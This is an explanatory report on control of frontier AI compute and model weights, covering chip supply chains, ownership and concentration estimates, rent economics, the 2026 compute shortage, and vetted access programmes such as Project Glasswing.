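# Who gets access to frontier AI compute and model weights

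## What frontier compute and model weights are, and what access to them means

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones at a given date. Making one takes a lot of compute, which is the processing capacity of AI chips. The result is a file of learned numbers, called model weights, that makes up the trained model. A few chip makers, cloud companies, AI developers and governments control most of the supply of compute and model weights. Any of them can act as a gatekeeper by refusing to let others use compute or a model. They can also grant privileged access, which is earlier or fuller use than others can get, or use on better terms.

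Economists and political scientists have long studied what happens when a small group hands out valuable permissions. Their predictions depend on the kind of good the group controls. Compute and weights are very different goods, because anyone with a weights file can copy it at almost no cost, while each additional chip has to be manufactured.

### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which developers set by training the model. The first stage of training, pre-training, uses the most computation. An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months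 and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations in parallel) or similar chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using selected examples and rewards for good outputs. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and every request uses chip time. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use more.

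The weights of Kimi K3, a model the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, fit on a consumer hard drive. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes.

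The file is of no practical use to its holder without a large set of chips to run the model. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one fragment of text, but the selection keeps changing, so the chips need to hold all of them in fast memory. The chip designer AMD (2026) described the file as setting a high bar for memory, and tested the model on eight of its MI355X chips. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, gives the easiest setup as eight of those or eight Nvidia B300s. The cloud company Hyperstack used an older chip, the Nvidia H100. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill almost twenty of them, and Hyperstack used 32 to leave room for the computation. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. This setup cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous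 use. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for serving many users efficiently.

### From the chip factory to the user

A question to ChatGPT depends on a chain of suppliers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, describes the chain as it stood around 2023. The application used OpenAI's GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. The table follows the chain from its start and marks where one supplier can refuse to supply the next. The market shares are from 2024 and 2025 and come from *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization.

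| Link in the chain | Main suppliers | What the supplier can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML, the only maker of the type that the newest chips need | A machine, and with it the ability to make advanced chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 80% of GPUs for AI; AMD; Google and Amazon for their own chips | An early place in the queue for a new chip |
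| Chip manufacture | TSMC, whose technology goes into 99% of AI accelerators by its own account | Production capacity for a rival design |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, with over half the market; Samsung; Micron | Memory, without which a finished processor cannot ship |
| Data center sites and power | Landowners, electricity suppliers | A grid connection |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with over 60% of the world market | Rental of chips, or rental at the scale a customer needs |
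| Model development | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and others | The model, a feature of it, or an account |
| Applications | Many companies | Service to an individual user |

Governments can intervene at any link. For example, US export controls on advanced Nvidia chips have made computing power a key constraint for Chinese developers, according to the Reuters report *China’s Moonshot pauses Kimi subscriptions amid hot demand, IPO push* in The Straits Times.

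Some refusals take effect faster than others. A developer can close an account in minutes, but if TSMC turned a chip designer away, the designer's customers would keep the chips they already had, and the shortage would build up over months or years. Suppliers near the start of the chain also compete for the same scarce inputs. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks how much of the world's advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity goes to the American designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

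Google designs chips, owns data centers, trains models and sells applications, so it depends on fewer outside companies than most companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Several of those cloud companies also develop their own models.

### Degrees of access to a model

"Access to a model" can mean at least seven things, and a gatekeeper may grant one while refusing the rest.

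Most people use a finished product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The developer decides which model answers, how many questions a subscriber may ask and which requests a filter blocks.

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A business can build a product on the API, but the weights stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the developer can log, limit or cut off its requests.

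With fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples and the developer trains an adjusted version of the model on them. The customer can use that version but cannot download it, and so depends on the developer to keep it available. *Deprecations* records that OpenAI notified developers in May 2026 of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning. According to an email quoted on its user forum in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers may start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and models already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models. One customer pointed out in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the service covered only variants of GPT-4.1 and, for reinforcement learning, o4-mini, all well behind the frontier by then.

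Developers give some organizations, which they choose as trusted partners, a version with fewer safeguards. These partners can make requests that the public version would block. A test by Moonshot AI gives a rough idea of how useful this access is. Moonshot ran competitors' models on 80 of its own coding tasks, some of them related to cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 13 tasks and refused one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten, which its cyber guard had caught. Moonshot sells a rival product and chose the tasks, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, but these may be the tasks that matter to a security company.

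Cloud companies also host other developers' models. The customer still sends requests through an API, but under a contract with the cloud company, which may add conditions. Databricks, for example, offers Moonshot's models to business customers but forbids those customers from using the models or their output to build a competing model. That rules out distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

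Inspection inside the developer serves evaluators and investigators rather than customers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) separates three levels by what an investigator can reach:

- black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and outward behavior
- grey-box access adds the records of a deployed system, such as its logs, prompts and tool calls
- white-box access takes in the weights, the training data and the process that produced them

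*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same three labels for outside testers and ties them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this scheme, black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a significant jump in capability would need at least grey-box access. An evaluator can have white-box access on the developer's own machines without receiving a copy of the model.

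Holding the weights gives the most complete access. The holder can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without asking anyone, and the developer cannot recall it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses. But models described as "open" come with varying conditions. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, developers can require a username and email address, or agreement to further terms, before a download starts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) set out to catalogue this practice. Moonshot at first offered K3 only through its own products and API, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* promised to release the weights by July 27, so for eleven days Moonshot was the only seller. The license released with the weights required a separate agreement from any company that sells access to hosted models and has revenue above $20 million a year. Interconnected's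 *Kimi’s Tightrope* called that threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep non-payers from using it.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Chip time | A shared computing cluster with no quotas or logins |
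| **Non-rival** | Secret model weights | Open model weights |

Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot faced the compute limit described in the top row of this table, though the weights themselves could have served any number of users. The Straits Times reported that by July 19 requests were approaching the limits of Moonshot's clusters, so the company stopped selling new consumer subscriptions and reserved its chips for people who had already paid.

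A developer can charge for secret weights only while other companies have no copy, because many companies can run the same file without wearing it out. A leak or a release permanently moves the weights one cell to the right. A license like K3's moves them part of the way back, because a large cloud company that ignored it would risk a lawsuit, though nothing technical stops an anonymous user from ignoring it. Even though weights are non-rival, their owner can lose money when a second company runs them, because that company may take some of the owner's customers.

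When a developer sells access through an API, it sells use of its secret weights and chip time together. If it turns a customer away, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has run out of chips or has chips to spare and prefers to keep the model from that customer. Open weights prevent only the second kind of refusal. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* expresses doubt that open models can fix concentration in AI, since whoever runs them still needs chips and cloud services from the same few suppliers.

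### Four kinds of income

Critics of the large AI companies often describe their profits as rent, which in economics means income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. Only some of the money fits that description. Hyperstack's cluster of 32 chips, for example, rents for $64 an hour. Suppose, using round, hypothetical figures for the costs, that the owner paid $1 million for the machines, expects them to last three years with no resale value, and rents them out around the clock. The purchase price then works out at $38 an hour, and electricity, space and staff cost another $16. The remaining $10 an hour is a return of just under 9% a year on the $1 million.

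That $10 is the ordinary return on investment. If investors could earn 9% on other projects of similar risk, they wouldn't buy the cluster for a lower return, so the return is part of the cost of having chips.

After the purchase, the million dollars is sunk, so the owner will keep the machines running at any price above $16. The other $48 is quasi-rent, because the owner would keep using the cluster without it, but only until the machines wore out. If a powerful customer forced the price down to $20, owners would keep running their existing clusters, but nobody would order a new one.

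Suppose demand jumps while the factories are fully booked for a year, and the price rises to $96. The additional $32 is scarcity rent, the amount by which the price exceeds the full cost of supplying chips, including an ordinary return. The rent exists because there are too few chips for the buyers who want them, not because anyone is withholding supply, and it shrinks as new chips arrive.

Finally, suppose a licensing rule bars some owners from renting out chips they already have, and the price rises to $120. The last $24 is rent created by restriction. It goes to the owners who still have permission, and it would disappear as soon as the rule was lifted, even if no new chips were added.

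| Price per hour | Running costs | Purchase cost | Ordinary return | Scarcity rent | Restriction rent | Quasi-rent (everything above running costs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $64 | $16 | $38 | $10 | – | – | $48 |
| $96 | $16 | $38 | $10 | $32 | – | $80 |
| $120 | $16 | $38 | $10 | $32 | $24 | $104 |

An outsider sees only the first column. To work out how much of a real price belongs in each of the other columns, one has to ask what would lower it, and distinguish the effect of more factories from that of a change in rules.

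Weights are harder to sort. Marty and Warin (2025) observe in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* that producing them is a large one-time expense, after which a developer can deploy the model widely at relatively low cost. Suppose a developer rents the cluster at $64 an hour, runs a secret model on it and collects $100 an hour from users. The $36 margin comes from a restriction, since it exists only because competitors lack the file, but it may also repay the cost of training. If training, including an ordinary return and an allowance for failed attempts, cost $36 for each hour of use, the developer is breaking even. If it cost $10, the other $26 is rent. Patents pose the same problem, and developers rarely publish the figures needed to tell how much of the margin is rent.

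Opening the weights should reduce that margin, since any host with enough chips can then compete. On the day of K3's release, Willison found seven companies selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $15 per million it produced. Similar chip costs could explain the matching prices, as could the license, if the larger hosts were paying Moonshot under separate agreements.

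## Who owns the compute and how it is rationed

Any host with enough chips can run an open model such as Kimi K3, but five American companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%. All five except Meta, which has no cloud business, rent out part of their compute.

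### How Epoch counts chips

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates this from sales. It converts Nvidia's revenue into a number of chips, then divides them among buyers using Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. It attributes every TPU (tensor processing unit, Google's own AI chip) to Google and every Trainium, Amazon's equivalent, to Amazon. To add up different chips, Epoch converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations with that of an Nvidia H100. One Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

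This unit leaves out memory, which determined how many chips Kimi K3 needed. Epoch AI therefore considers the conversion most accurate for training. Rented chips count as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out. Some chips are counted weeks or months before anyone uses them, because Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler.

Epoch AI has revised its estimates. In March 2026 it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed its volumes. In April it found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 5%. That error explains most of the gap between the 71% and an earlier published figure of about two-thirds, since removing 5% from the total raises a 67% share to about 70%. Google held about 5 million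 H100-equivalents and Meta 2.3 million, so Google's lead is much larger than these revisions.

Epoch's ownership series ends in December 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, chips sold during 2026 would make up about 70% of all capacity by the end of that year, so the ownership figures could date quickly.

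Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records show where they go. Epoch used these records to estimate that the United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips.

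Customs records do not identify the final owner, and the other evidence on owners in 2026 is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter. That equals 40% of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025, though Anthropic planned to buy some of the year's TPUs. But Nvidia told investors that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

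### Owners and users

OpenAI uses more compute than almost any other developer and owns very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five American developers were using at the end of 2025, whoever owned the machines:

| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
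| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centers |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but some were still awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working total at 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share is 38% of the higher total and about half of the lower one. Epoch concluded that it was "probably" less than half. Smaller developers, hosts of open models and the systems that choose advertisements and posts use much of the rest.

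OpenAI's figure is the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. Anthropic's figure depends on a memo in which OpenAI described its competitor to investors. Epoch had to guess how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI labs rather than to advertising and other business.

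Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, on chips that the developers may be unable to redirect to research. Estimates of the two developers' compute change by around 10% to 25% depending on whether these chips are counted.

The 5% figure understates the compute Chinese developers can use because they also rent chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access to rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of its compute in clusters that can train the most advanced models.

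The owner of the compute decides whether to renew a contract and at what price, but the tenant decides what runs on the chips until the contract ends.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how concentrated a market is. They square each company's percentage market share and add the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten companies of equal size scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Because of the squaring, one large company raises the index more than several small ones with the same combined share.

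For owners of AI compute, Google's 25% contributes 625. The other four hyperscalers hold 46% between them. If they held equal parts of 11.5%, each would contribute about 132 and all four 529:

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

The remaining 29% adds little to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as long as many small owners share it. The index of 1,154 falls between 1,000 and 1,800, a range US antitrust agencies describe as moderately concentrated. Their merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by 1,154 gives 8.7, so ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as a market with nine equal companies.

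The index is lowest if the four hold equal shares, but other splits do not change the conclusion. If one of them matched Google's 25%, another held the remaining 21% and the other two held nothing, the index would still be only 1,691.

Two papers from 2026 apply the same formula to other parts of the industry and get very different results. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index at each stage of the supply chain and finds that it is low for models and cloud computing but rises steeply toward the factories. High-bandwidth memory, with three suppliers, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, scores 8,100 because TSMC does about 90% of it.

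Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract ties such as partnerships, sales and investments from more than 13,000 public documents, then measured each company's share of them. On the 10,000-point HHI scale, ties between companies score 200 overall and 540 for compute and hardware. A tie counts the same whether it is worth $1 million or $10 billion, and Cen and colleagues note that weighting by revenue would probably give a higher figure. They also say concentration has risen over time. Two of their three measures support this, including the share of ties held by the top 10% of companies, but the third, the reciprocal of the HHI, also rose, which points to less concentration.

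| What is counted | HHI | Source of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by owner | about 1,150 | Epoch AI |
| World compute in use, by developer (the five above) | about 330 | Epoch AI |
| Compute of those five alone, by developer | about 2,220 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud revenue | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, by provider | 1,149 | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | Akimitsu |
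| Frontier models released in 2025, by country | about 4,000 | Akimitsu |
| Ties between companies in compute and hardware | 540 | Cen and colleagues |
| Location of AI compute acquired since 2022, by country | about 5,300 | Epoch AI |

The second and third rows use the same data but define the market differently. The second treats the five developers as small customers in a world market of 16 million H100-equivalents, while the third treats them as the whole market. The second definition is right for chip purchases, because a maker of advertising systems competes with OpenAI when both order from Nvidia, and the third is right when a business is choosing between frontier models, because the two companies don't compete there.

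The country rows have high values because two countries dominate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of compute acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, and those two shares alone contribute 5,284 to the index. For models, Akimitsu reports a country index of 5,539 in 2026, but it is based on only 23 releases. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organizations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, which gives the lower figure in the table.

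The OpenRouter row is a weak guide to the market for models. Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of activity on that one marketplace in July 2026, but China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. An index weighted by revenue would probably be well above 1,149.

Cloud revenue, by contrast, is too broad a measure, because it includes storage and ordinary computing unrelated to AI. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* puts the three largest providers' share of that revenue at 67% in the second quarter of 2026. Akimitsu's figure of 1,410 is based on their 2025 share, which was 63%.

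Customers can also face a difficult market even when the index of ownership concentration is moderate. The calculation includes Meta's chips, which nobody can rent, and treats Amazon and Google as unrelated although both have invested in Anthropic. A startup that needs 10,000 connected chips next month has fewer than nine possible suppliers.

### Why few companies can enter

In a 2025 study, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra attribute concentration among model developers to economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent. Akimitsu considers the study the most rigorous on the subject.

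The economy of scale comes from the one-time cost of training. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on training. One sells 500 million hours of chip time, so training adds $2 to the cost of each hour. The other sells 50 million hours, so training adds $20. The smaller developer has to charge more, lose money or train a cheaper model. There is also an economy of scope, because one general-purpose model can write software, translate and answer customers' questions, which spreads the same training cost over several products.

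Spending on compute has grown very fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Hyperscalers can pay for data centers with profits from their older businesses, and by May 2026 their capital spending took up most of their operating profits.

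Even a buyer with enough money can't get chips at short notice. By August 2024, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips were only just coming to market, Google had ordered 400,000 of one model, the GB200, worth about $15 billion. By January 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell equipment, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. A new buyer has to wait behind these orders. It also needs electricity, and Akimitsu notes that a typical new power plant in the US waits about five years for a grid connection.

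SpaceXAI became a large owner of compute by building its own data centers in Memphis, and had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Developers with far less compute can also build models close to the frontier. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Moonshot's experience with K3 suggests that a shortage of compute hurts such developers most after launch, when customers arrive.

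### From the factory to the customer

The rationing of compute starts with chip production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, while the processors themselves were in adequate supply. The shortage spread to other inputs in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites reports from TSMC and the main memory makers that buyers want far more of every core input than the factories can supply. Some customers were offering twice the regular price.

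IFP studied whether sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which need a US license, would leave fewer chips for American buyers. Its reasoning applies to any two customers. One customer's order reduces the other's supply if both need the same input, if the factories making that input are running at full capacity, and if that capacity would otherwise have served the other customer. IFP considered it highly likely that all three conditions held in 2026.

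The offers of double the regular price are also evidence that manufacturers allocate capacity through a queue, which the customers making these offers are trying to skip. If manufacturers sold every slot to the highest bidder, there would be no regular price to exceed.

Chip designers then divide the finished chips among their customers. Nvidia's five largest customers account for slightly over half of its data center revenue. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates Microsoft's share at 21%, Meta's at 13%, Amazon's and Google's at about 9% each, and Oracle's at 7% to 8%. Epoch also assumes that these customers pay less per chip than the average buyer. The lower price could reflect preferential treatment or an ordinary quantity discount. Nvidia may accept a lower price for large early orders because they reduce its risk when it commits to factory capacity a year or more ahead.

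Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, so it doesn't have to buy all its chips from Nvidia. But it still competes for packaging and memory, and one industry analyst has claimed that a TPU shortage forced Google to buy large quantities of Nvidia chips.

Each owner then decides how much compute to keep for itself. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and also sells Google's Gemini models to businesses. The other half supports search, advertising, Google DeepMind's research and other internal work. DeepMind cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta split its compute roughly evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems. Meta then moved more of its compute to frontier AI and began renting from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

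Cloud companies rent out much of the compute they offer on long contracts. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute this way, so it keeps the same chips for several years. These contracts protect the customer from price rises and assure the cloud company of income while it pays off the machines. Customers who come later can't get those chips, even if they would pay more.

The longest commitments can lead a cloud company to build a whole site for one customer. Amazon built a campus in Indiana, part of its Project Rainier, to supply Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, half of all those Amazon had deployed by early 2026. A cloud company is unlikely to build on that scale without a long commitment, and a customer that lacks a long record or a wealthy backer would struggle to make one.

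### Investments that return as cloud spending

Several cloud companies have bought shares in the developers that rent from them. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had committed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that these arrangements could affect other developers' access to compute and make it costlier for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch clouds.

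In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in an AI developer, which agrees to spend $8 billion of it on that company's cloud. If supplying the compute costs the cloud company $5 billion, it earns a $3 billion margin, which reduces the net cost of its shares to $7 billion. Its reported revenue rises by $8 billion, all of it funded with its own cash. The developer gets an assured supply of chips and has $2 billion left to spend freely.

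Both sides have ordinary reasons to agree. The developer can pay for compute before it has revenue, and the investor gets a customer large enough to justify a new data center. But a competing cloud cannot win the $8 billion even with cheaper chips, and a developer without such an investor has to look for compute in whatever capacity remains.

The investor may also earn money from the developer's customers. When cloud companies sell Anthropic's models, Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on those sales. The payments came to $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue.

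Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion, and Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. Later deals have been larger and less exclusive. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. In April it renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft, which keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. That month Anthropic also expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google and began renting compute from CoreWeave.

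Chip designers have started to invest too. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI, but its chief executive later described that amount as "never a commitment". By February 2026 reporters were reporting a deal nearer $20 billion, one of several conflicting accounts that Cen and colleagues found in their documents. Nvidia has a strong interest in OpenAI's ability to pay. Nvidia said in its annual filing that one AI research company had contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers, and Epoch AI thinks this was very likely OpenAI.

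OpenAI and Anthropic each now use several cloud providers, which weakens the idea that an investor can keep a developer dependent on it. But they gained this freedom as their revenue grew, and smaller developers may have less bargaining power.

### The shortage of 2026

An H100 on a one-year rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 by 2024. A chip's price normally falls as newer models overtake it. But by May 2026, renting a GPU cost about 30% more per hour than at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI.

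The most likely cause was demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, largely because businesses were paying for models that write software and carry out long tasks. It reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in that quarter and $6 billion in the next. In June, Epoch researchers found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

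To get more chips, Anthropic agreed to rent data center capacity from a competitor, SpaceXAI, for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is paying a large premium over the usual price. The rate would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour if the whole sum paid for Colossus 1, but the true rate is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, also became a SpaceX tenant.

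Smaller companies had fewer options. When Moonshot ran short of chips for K3 in July, it turned away new subscribers rather than raising its price until demand matched supply.

Higher prices attracted more supply. Klein (2026) found in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings had reached 2.5% of national output in the third quarter, about twice its average from 2009 to 2024. Investment was also rising further up the supply chain, but GPUs and memory were still scarce in November.

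### Price and relationships

Companies keep a large part of the world's compute for their own use, so it never has a market price. Meta had 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Google kept half of its own outside its cloud division. Together these come to about 4.8 million, or 24% of all H100-equivalents sold, and managers at the two companies decide who uses them. The true share is higher because Microsoft and Amazon also keep chips for their own models and products.

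Money clearly mattered for the rest. Anthropic more than tripled its quarterly spending between the first and third quarters of 2026, during a shortage, and a direct competitor was willing to supply it. Few companies could have signed a contract for $15 billion a year, but Anthropic had the revenue and investors to do it.

The 30% rise in rental prices is therefore hard to interpret. It covers only the capacity left after owners had set aside their own share and long-term tenants had taken theirs. If less capacity had been tied up this way, more chips would have reached the open market, but the companies holding them would have become bidders too. Rental prices rose 30% while some buyers offered double for factory inputs, which suggests that queues and existing contracts were absorbing much of the shortage.

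An early lead in compute doesn't last long when total capacity is growing quickly. If capacity triples in a year, a company that keeps all its chips and buys none ends the year with a third of its former share. To hold its share, it has to keep winning new allocations, so a place in the queue for next year's chips is worth more than a large stock of old ones. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of working compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their share started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world total, they would use 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Much less compute would be left for other buyers well before the five years were up.

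## How developers decide who may use their strongest models

A developer with enough chips still has to decide whose requests to run on them. For most models, it accepts anyone who pays and agrees to the terms. Since April 2026, though, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their strongest cybersecurity models only to users they have vetted. Anthropic now also requires vetting for some biology research.

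### Structured access

The approach is older than these models. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) used the term for arrangements in which a developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model without direct access to them.

Shevlane distinguishes between giving people a model's file and letting them use the model. A developer that gives out the file loses control of it, but one that keeps the file on its own servers can let people use the model in some ways and not others.

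Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. They include software, such as a filter on the model's outputs, and procedures, such as vetting applicants, capping their requests and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Developers also need modification and reproduction controls, which keep users from altering the model or building their own version without the restrictions. Developers withhold the weights, guard them against theft and may cap requests so that nobody can collect enough outputs to train another model on them, which is called distillation.

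Publishing only part of a model doesn't achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could still use the whole chatbot.

OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early case of structured access. OpenAI approved each user and classed each proposed use as generally safe, prohibited or in need of individual review. Shevlane noted that OpenAI did this for commercial reasons as well as out of fear of mass-produced disinformation, so the two motives were already hard to separate then.

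Critics say structured access concentrates power in developers, who may profit from their own decisions. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, perhaps through a shared hub hosting many developers' models. Shevlane also argued that open release gives each user the freedom to run a model but no say in how others use it. Neither answer does much to meet the objection while the developer sets the rules alone, as Anthropic largely did in April 2026.

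### Project Glasswing

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but its programming skill made it unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker can use, and at writing exploits, the programs that use them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

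The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic offered the model to trusted partners through a program called Project Glasswing. It named eleven: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million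 for each of the first 50 or so organizations. Once the credits ran out, organizations would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Many of those left out had a professional interest in the model. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes security start-ups in San Francisco, systems integrators on the US East Coast and allied governments reading the list of partners and finding only a few American corporations.

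### How access widened

Anthropic opened the program in steps over the next seven months.

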